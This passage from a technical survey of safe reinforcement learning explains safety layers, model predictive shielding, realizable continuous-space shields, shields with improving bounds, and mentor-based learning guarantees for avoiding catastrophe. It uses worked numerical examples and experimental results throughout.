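$$a^*=a-\left[\frac{c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a-C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right]_+g(s).$$

Suppose the value is 0.85, the limit is 0.9, $g=(0.1,0)$ and the agent proposes $a=(1,0.5)$. The predicted value is 0.95, which is 0.05 over the limit. The bracketed term equals $0.05/0.01=5$, so the layer changes the action to $(0.5,0.5)$. With several limits, the formula is exact only if at most one of them requires a correction at a time.

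In four simulated tasks, a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the boundaries. DDPG with the safety layer never violated a limit during training, in ten runs per task. Agents that were instead penalised near the boundaries still committed many violations, and in the spaceship tasks only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target. However, the network had first trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, which could end in violations. Dalal and colleagues argue that in a real plant, a cautious backup system would step in before any damage occurred.

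The layer looks only one step ahead, so it needs a safety margin to allow for inertia. In the spaceship tasks, the margin was 0.05 in a corridor of width 1. A fixed margin $m$ is enough only up to a speed of $\sqrt{2Bm}$. For the train above, a margin of 50 metres is enough at 10 metres per second but not at 20, whereas the barrier function's margin grows with speed.

More accurate predictions also did not always make the layer safer. When Dalal and colleagues kept the same random action throughout each training episode, the model predicted more accurately but the layer worked less well. They attribute this to less varied data. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) later included the layer in a toolkit for autonomous driving. Ju and colleagues' shield for a walking robot makes a similar correction but uses a safety critic to look further ahead.

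### Simulating a backup controller

If no formula for $h$ is available, the program can simulate an emergency manoeuvre instead. In *model predictive shielding*, it does the following before every action:

1. It predicts the state after the proposed action.
2. From there, it simulates a backup controller, such as full braking, until the system reaches a state in which it can safely remain, such as a standstill.
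3. If the whole simulated path is safe, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup controller acts for this time step.

If the model is correct and the backup controller can keep the system safe from its starting state, it can also do so from every state the system reaches later. This is because the program allows an action only after checking that the backup works from the next state, and each step of the backup follows a path the program has already checked. For the train, the simulation gives the same numbers as the table above.

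Feng and colleagues point out that most methods that analyse safety at runtime guarantee it for only a limited number of steps. A backup that ends in a permanently safe state removes this limit. But the simulation takes time at every step, and it has to cover every possible path if the outcome is partly random.

The choice of backup controller also determines how many false alarms the shield raises. If a car's backup controller can only brake, the shield forbids speeds at which the car could still steer around an obstacle.

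### Ensuring that an allowed action exists

In the driving study, the rules could conflict and forbid every action. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check for such conflicts before the agent starts. A shield is *realizable* if

$$\text{for every } o \text{ and } m \text{ there is an action } a \text{ such that } \varphi(a,o,m) \text{ holds},$$

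where $o$ is what the agent observes, $m$ is what the shield remembers and $\varphi$ stands for the safety requirements. A few observations with a safe action are not enough. The check treats the environment as an opponent that may choose any observation.

The requirements are formulas in a temporal logic that can include real numbers, so the check covers continuous spaces without dividing them into cells. Such a check might never finish in general, but Kim and colleagues prove that it always finishes if the relevant part of the next state follows from the current state and the action. If the check fails, the engineer has to change the requirements. Once it succeeds, the shield can replace any unsafe action with the closest safe one.

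One test of this approach used a simulated robot that had to reach a target among unknown obstacles, using lidar. At each step, the robot turned and then moved forwards or backwards. The shield forbade turns that could hit something nearby and limited how far the robot could move. It also forbade repeating a recent action in the same position, to stop the robot from going back and forth in front of an obstacle. It detected repeats by rounding positions and actions to a grid.

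This extra rule could leave the robot without any allowed action. The table shows in how many of 500 episodes this happened when Kim and colleagues skipped the check:

| Steps remembered | Action grid size 3 | Action grid size 5 | Action grid size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

A longer memory forbids more actions, and each entry forbids a larger share of them when the grid is coarser. With 100 steps and a grid size of 30, the problem never occurred in the test, but the realizability check showed that it could. Five hundred episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

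The main experiment used requirements that had passed the check. Without a shield, four trained agents collided in 1% to 4% of episodes, and a fifth agent without lidar access collided in 78%. The collision rules reduced all these rates to zero. The fifth agent reached its target in 22% of episodes without a shield and in 40% with the collision rules. The rule against repetition and the choice of the closest safe action raised this to 69%.

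With the rule against repetition, however, the fifth agent again collided in about 1% of episodes. The lidar measures distance in only a limited number of directions, so it can miss part of an obstacle. The robot provably always has an action that meets the requirements, but these can cover only what the sensors detect. Kim and colleagues also leave open how to guarantee that the program finds a safe action quickly enough.

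In a second environment, four agents had to cross the same area while keeping their distance from one another. The positions of all the agents were known, and the shield reduced collision rates from between 35% and 49% to zero. The unshielded agents had not learned to avoid one another, so this result gives little evidence of how the shield would compare with safety training.

Checking realizability would also expose the mistake of using the remaining distance as a barrier for the train. A train travelling at 20 metres per second with 10 metres left can't meet a rule that it must not pass the end within the next second. The engineer could then require, from the start, that the train have enough distance left to stop. Feng and colleagues' proof that a safe action exists covers only states that meet such a requirement. This is sufficient because the shield never lets the train leave those states.

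### Loosening the shield as measurements arrive

When parts of the model are unknown, a shield has to assume the worst, which can make the agent very slow. Feng and colleagues' shields become less strict as the agent takes measurements. In one example, the train responds to a command $u$ with an actual acceleration of $\theta u+\varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown constants. The shield knows only a lower bound $\underline\theta$ and an upper bound $\bar\varphi$, so it relies on a braking rate of

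$$\underline\theta B-\bar\varphi.$$

Suppose $B=1$ and the initial bounds are 0.6 and 0.1. The guaranteed braking rate is then 0.5, and the train needs 400 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, the rate rises to 0.85 and the distance falls to 235 metres.

The engineer uses proof software to prove safety once, for all possible values of the bounds. The proof must show that the shield's condition keeps the train safe, that every allowed action preserves the condition, and that some action is always available. It must also show that better bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. While the train is running, the program only inserts the current bounds into a formula. In the experiments, shielding added at most 15% to the running time.

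Measurements contain noise, so any bound based on them could be wrong. In another example, the track has an unknown slope, which adds an acceleration $f(x)$ at position $x$. It changes by at most $k$ per metre. If the train measured values $\omega_i$ at positions $x_i$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$f(x)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\big(\omega_i+k|x-x_i|\big)+\sigma z_\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

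holds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, and $z_\varepsilon$ is about 4.75 for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. With $\sigma=0.1$, a single measurement requires an allowance of 0.48 for noise, while 25 equally weighted ones reduce it to 0.095. But more distant measurements increase the term with $k$, because the slope may have changed since then.

Every new bound uses up part of a *safety budget*, the total probability of failure that the engineer accepts. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stop changing and the shield remains in force. The agent can learn when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must decide without seeing the measured values, because otherwise it could pick the most favourable ones and make the train look safer than it is. For the same reason, the program doesn't reuse measurements in later steps.

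Feng and colleagues compared this shield with one that kept its initial bounds and with no shield at all. The returns come from tests after training, and the crashes from training:

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, fixed bounds | Return, improving bounds | Crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, steeper changes relative to noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
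| Train on varied tracks, more noise relative to changes | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash in any task, during or after training. With improving bounds, the agents also recovered most or all of the return they had lost with fixed bounds. In the bridge task, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. With fixed bounds, the robot could never learn where the bridge was, so the shield never let it cross.

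These agents improved their shields through ordinary measurements, whereas the tabular shield improves only after an accident. But the engineer has to know the form of the equations, the distribution of the noise and limits such as $k$. If rain weakened the train's brakes halfway through a journey, $\theta$ would no longer be constant, and the shield would keep using a braking rate that the train could no longer achieve.

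## What can be guaranteed about states never seen before

A shield can block a mistake the agent has never made only by assuming some connection between states, such as a justified radius, a learned distance or a model of the dynamics. A record of past mistakes can't supply this connection by itself. Suppose an agent crashed after taking action $a$ in state $s_0$ and is now considering $a$ in a new state $s$. The same record could come from an environment where $a$ is safe in $s$ or from one where $a$ is fatal there, so no program can use the record to tell which is true, however close $s$ is to $s_0$ and however many other crashes the record contains.

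Any guarantee about new states therefore needs a further assumption. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that the agent can ask a mentor what to do, and that the mentor's answer for one state is nearly right in similar states. The paper proves what these two assumptions can and cannot guarantee.

### A model with a mentor

The agent faces $T$ states one after another. In each state $s_t$ it either picks an action $a_t$ itself or asks the mentor, who follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$ and shows it the action $\pi^m(s_t)$. The payoff $\mu_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the step passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is then the probability of getting through all $T$ steps, and the agent's *regret* is how far it falls short of the mentor:

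$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t).$$

If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 99% and the agent with probability 95%, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want both the expected regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as $T$ grows. Most theory of online learning, where an agent must perform well while it learns, requires only that the average regret per step approach zero. An agent could meet that weaker goal while its total number of accidents kept growing.

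The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never sees the payoffs, because in practice people observe whether an accident happened but not how likely it was.

A small regret also means little if the mentor is dangerous. If the mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 1% and the agent with probability 0.1%, the regret is only 0.009. In their 2025 conference presentation, Plaut and colleagues instead compare the natural logarithms of the two probabilities, which differ by 2.3 in this example and so reflect the tenfold gap.

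### Local generalization

The link between states is an assumption called *local generalization*. For some constant $L$ and all states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

The first term is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in state $s$ with the mentor's action for $s$. The second is the chance in the same state $s$ with the action the mentor would take in $s'$. The right-hand side is $L$ times the distance between the two states, so using the mentor's action from a nearby state can lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe only slightly.

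This differs from the Lipschitz condition on safety margins, which compares the same action in two states. The two are related if the mentor always takes the safest action and every action's payoff changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Using the mentor's action for $s'$ in $s$ then lowers the payoff by at most $2L\|s-s'\|$ compared with the mentor's action for $s$. This is because the mentor's action for $s'$ is at least as good in $s'$ as its action for $s$, and moving from $s'$ to $s$ changes each action's payoff by at most $L\|s-s'\|$.

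Small losses add up quickly. If $L=2$ and the agent borrows an answer from a state 0.01 away, it loses at most 0.02 on that step. But if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent loses the full 0.02 on each of 100 steps, its chance of getting through all of them safely is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. To keep that chance at 99% even if every step carries the maximum loss, the agent would have to borrow only from states within about 0.00005. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit how often the agent acts differently from the mentor, as well as the loss each time.

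### Two impossibility results

Without local generalization, an agent that rarely asks for help has no hope of solving even a very simple problem. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, each state is a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They divide this range into equal sections and choose one at random. The mentor takes action 1 in the chosen section and action 0 everywhere else, and taking a different action from the mentor's is immediately fatal.

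Suppose the agent takes a million steps through 31,600 sections and can ask the mentor 1,000 questions. It has about a 3% chance of asking in the chosen section. If it doesn't ask there, it will almost certainly fail. If it takes action 0 in every section it hasn't asked about, it fails when it reaches the chosen one, which it visits about 32 times. Trying action 1 in a section it hasn't asked about is nearly always fatal too. So the agent fails about 97% of the time, although the mentor never does.

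Local generalization makes single mistakes milder, but it doesn't remove the problem. In a second construction, each section has its own safe action, chosen by a coin toss. The wrong action is harmless at the edges, and its risk grows by $L$ per unit of distance towards the middle. Local generalization holds because an answer from another section comes from at least as far away as the nearest edge.

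With $L=1$ and the same numbers as before, a wrong action lowers the agent's chance of getting through that step by 0.000008 on average. The agent knows the right action in at most 1,000 of the 31,600 sections and has to guess in the others, so it is wrong about 480,000 times. Its chance of getting through all million steps is about 2%. With 100 million steps, 10,000 questions and a million sections, the chance drops to about four in a million.

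The number of sections can be neither too small nor too large. With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask in each one. With a million sections and a million steps, the wrong actions would be so mild that an agent that was always wrong would still get through about 78% of the time. Plaut and colleagues prove that a suitable number in between always exists if the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks to zero. In the worst case, any such agent's regret approaches 1, even if it knows $L$ and all the states in advance.

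### Policies simple enough to learn

In the second construction, the mentor's policy becomes more complicated as $T$ grows, because the safe action can change at every section boundary. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity in two standard ways.

The *VC dimension* of a class of policies is the largest number of states to which its policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. Take the policies that brake whenever the gap to the car in front is below some threshold. For a single gap, some of these policies brake and others don't. For any two gaps, such as 10 and 20 metres, no policy brakes at the larger but not at the smaller, so the VC dimension is 1.

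The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an opponent can force when it chooses each state after seeing the learner's earlier predictions, as long as some policy in the class still fits all the answers. With braking thresholds, the opponent can always present the middle of the remaining range and declare the learner's prediction wrong. If the threshold has 1,024 possible values, this forces ten mistakes. If it can be any real number, the opponent can halve the range forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) gives the standard result that when the dimension is infinite, the opponent can make any learner wrong on half of all steps on average.

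*Smoothed* inputs weaken the opponent, who can choose only a probability distribution for the next state. This distribution can give no region more than $1/\sigma$ times its probability under a uniform distribution. With $\sigma=0.1$, a region that covers a thousandth of the space can receive a probability of at most 1%, so the opponent can't keep placing states in ever narrower regions. In a continuous space, this rule gives each point probability zero, so smoothed states almost never repeat exactly.

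The main positive theorem applies when the Littlestone dimension is finite, for any sequence of states, or when the VC dimension is finite and the states are smoothed. In both cases, there is an algorithm whose expected regret and share of steps on which it asks a question approach zero.

### How the agent decides when to ask

The algorithm combines a standard learning method called Hedge with a distance threshold $r$. For two actions, it works as follows:

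1. The program replaces the class with a finite set of representative policies and gives them equal weights.
2. At each step, it usually draws one of these policies at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and looks at the action the policy proposes.
3. On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of policies that would have acted differently.
4. At every step, it also looks for the nearest stored state in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that state is farther away than $r$, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
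5. If it has not asked, the agent takes the proposed action.

Like PI-SRL, the algorithm treats unfamiliar states as risky. The proof shows how small $r$ has to be. A proposal is wrong if it differs from the mentor's action. Hedge limits the number of wrong proposals, because policies that are often wrong lose weight. The threshold limits the cost of each, because the agent acts alone only if the mentor took the same action within a distance of $r$. The difference between the two products is never larger than the sum of the losses at each step, so

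$$R_T\le L\,r\times(\text{number of wrong proposals}).$$

In the example with $L=2$ and $r=0.01$, an agent with only 5 wrong proposals in 100 steps loses at most 10 percentage points.

The agent also doesn't ask too often. When the threshold makes it ask even though the proposal was right, the new state is farther than $r$ from every stored state with the same answer. A bounded space has room for only a limited number of such states, which is also why a fixed distance threshold limits the number of accidents. If the proposal was wrong, the new state can be close to old ones, but Hedge already limits how often this happens.

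The table shows how the theoretical limits change when $T$ becomes 100,000 times larger, ignoring logarithms:

| Numbers in the state | Wrong proposals | Cost of each | Regret | Share of steps with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 10 | ÷ 100 | ÷ 10 | ÷ 3.2 |
| 10 | × 1.7 | ÷ 3.0 | ÷ 1.7 | ÷ 1.3 |

These improvements don't mean an agent becomes safer the longer it runs. The threshold depends on $T$, so a longer planned run requires a stricter threshold from the start.

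Plaut and colleagues also give an algorithm for states described by a single number, which works for braking thresholds even if an opponent chooses the exact states. The algorithm divides the line into short intervals, has the agent ask the mentor once in each, and splits an interval in half when the agent has used it often. Suppose the states lie between 0 and 1, the mentor's action changes at one point, and $L=2$. Over a million steps, with 10,000 starting intervals, the agent asks at most 50,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 8 percentage points below the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension is enough in general when an opponent chooses the exact states.

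### Where danger changes suddenly

Local generalization fails if a tiny change in the state makes the mentor's answer fatal. In the lorry example, holding speed for another second is safe at a gap of 20 metres but causes a crash at a slightly smaller gap. If the mentor holds speed at every safe gap, reusing its answer from 20 metres can be fatal when the gap is a centimetre smaller, and no finite $L$ is large enough.

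This problem disappears if the mentor is more cautious and brakes whenever the gap is below 25 metres. The mentor then holds speed only at gaps of at least 25 metres, while holding speed is fatal only below 20. The agent could crash only by copying an answer from a gap more than 5 metres larger than its own, so local generalization holds with $L=0.2$ per metre. Whether local generalization holds therefore depends on the mentor's habits as well as on the environment.

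*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres probably carry a similar cancer risk, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, local generalization might fail for a description that records size as a single number. The paper argues that a better description would then place the two spots far apart, and that the agent needn't know this description as long as it can measure how far a new state is from the stored ones.

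This reply makes the assumption easier to satisfy but shifts the difficulty to the distance measure. A description that puts every state at least $1/L$ from every other always satisfies local generalization, because payoffs can't differ by more than 1. But if the threshold is small, the agent then has to ask the mentor in every new state. A useful description has to keep similar states close together while separating those where the mentor's answer would be dangerous. ADVICE's error bound depends on a similar separation between safe and unsafe pairs. The world model that Mootz and colleagues tested did not provide this separation, since its embeddings barely reflected a dangerous block. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs perfect distances, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, something nobody has built.

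### When the agent cannot start again

The first model compares the agent with the mentor in the states the agent reached, and requires only that the agent avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper also requires the agent to earn reward, in an environment that is never reset and where some mistakes are permanent. It compares separate runs of the agent and the mentor from the same start, so if the mentor stays on the road and the agent ends up in a ditch, every later step in the ditch counts as a loss.

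Here local generalization means that if the agent reuses the mentor's answer from a nearby state, the probabilities of the possible next states can change only slightly. Each reused answer then has only a small chance of taking the agent off the mentor's path, but if that happens, the agent can lose reward on all the remaining steps. Plaut and colleagues prove that the lost reward is at most $T+1$ times the bound on the expected total loss in the catastrophe model. If that bound approaches zero, so does the average reward lost per step.

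Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only finite state spaces, where an agent with enough time can ask about every state. The new one covers infinite spaces, but the number of questions can be enormous. For a state of $d$ numbers, the limit grows as

$$T^{(2d+1)/(2d+2)}.$$

Ignoring constants, this gives 100,000 questions in a million steps for two numbers and more than 500,000 for ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a known class of policies and a fully observable state, and finding the representative policies takes a lot of computation.

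Smoothness is also a stronger assumption here, because it applies to the environment's transitions. In a deterministic simulator with continuous states, the current state and action determine the next state, so smoothness fails for every $\sigma>0$. Without smoothness, the guarantee needs a finite Littlestone dimension, but even the simple class of braking thresholds has an infinite one.

In earlier experimental work, *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) proposed an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid irreversible states, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table, and requests human intervention only when needed.

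### Stopping when the evidence is ambiguous

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) replaces distance with disagreement between policies. Its program has recordings of an expert's states and actions in a training environment, and of the expert's states alone in a new environment. The program keeps the policies that fit the training recordings, follows one of them and uses several others as *validators*. It stops as soon as a validator would act differently from the policy it is following.

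The program needs only a small number of validators. If it draws 99 validators and one more policy from the same distribution, the extra policy has at most a 1% chance of being the first to disagree. Goel and colleagues extend this argument to every policy that fits the recordings, including the expert's if it belongs to the policy class. The agent therefore usually stops before it departs from the expert's behaviour.

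The algorithm guarantees that the agent rarely stops in the training environment and that, in the new environment, it incurs little more cost than the expert until it stops. It needs recordings from the new environment and a known class of policies, but no measure of distance between states. The guarantee doesn't cover costs incurred after the agent stops, so it is useful only where stopping is safe.

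### Learning from the agent's own mistakes

A mentor's answer identifies a suitable action before the agent does any harm. A crash record comes too late to prevent the first accident, and it rules out only one action in one state. Local generalization doesn't extend the record to neighbouring states, because the inequality covers only actions the mentor would take. The crash label also doesn't justify ruling out the action within a radius of that state unless the safety margin has been measured.

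An agent can still learn from its own mistakes if it knows a simple enough class of policies. *Private Online Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) describes a standard algorithm that, if some policy in the class is always right, makes no more mistakes than the class's Littlestone dimension. With two actions and 1,024 possible braking thresholds, the limit is ten. If every mistake caused a recognisable accident, the agent could learn the threshold from at most ten accidents, even if no state ever repeated.

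Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act, for a reward of zero. The reward for acting is at most 1 and has no lower limit. The agent knows one situation in which acting has a positive expected reward, and this expected reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. At a distance $x$ from that situation, the expected reward for acting is therefore greater than $-Lx$.

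The program never acts outside a trusted region with radius $\ln T$. It divides this region into small cubes and measures the reward whenever the agent acts in one. If the average reward in a cube is negative even after allowing for noise and differences within the cube, the program permanently forbids acting there. This method resembles a database of mistakes with fixed cells, but it uses measured losses and a known $L$ to decide when to close a cell.

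When situations are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the average regret per step approaches zero. However, Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is at distance $T$ from the known one. An agent can even have an infinite expected loss if it acts in its first situation without checking how unfamiliar that situation is.

The losses inside the trusted region can also be large. With a million steps and $L=2$, the radius is about 14, so a single action can lose the agent about 28 times the highest reward for one step. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any fixed loss. Their guarantee therefore suits an agent that can survive its mistakes and measure how bad they were. A database of fatal crashes contains no mistakes that the agent survived and no measurements of how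 bad each mistake was.
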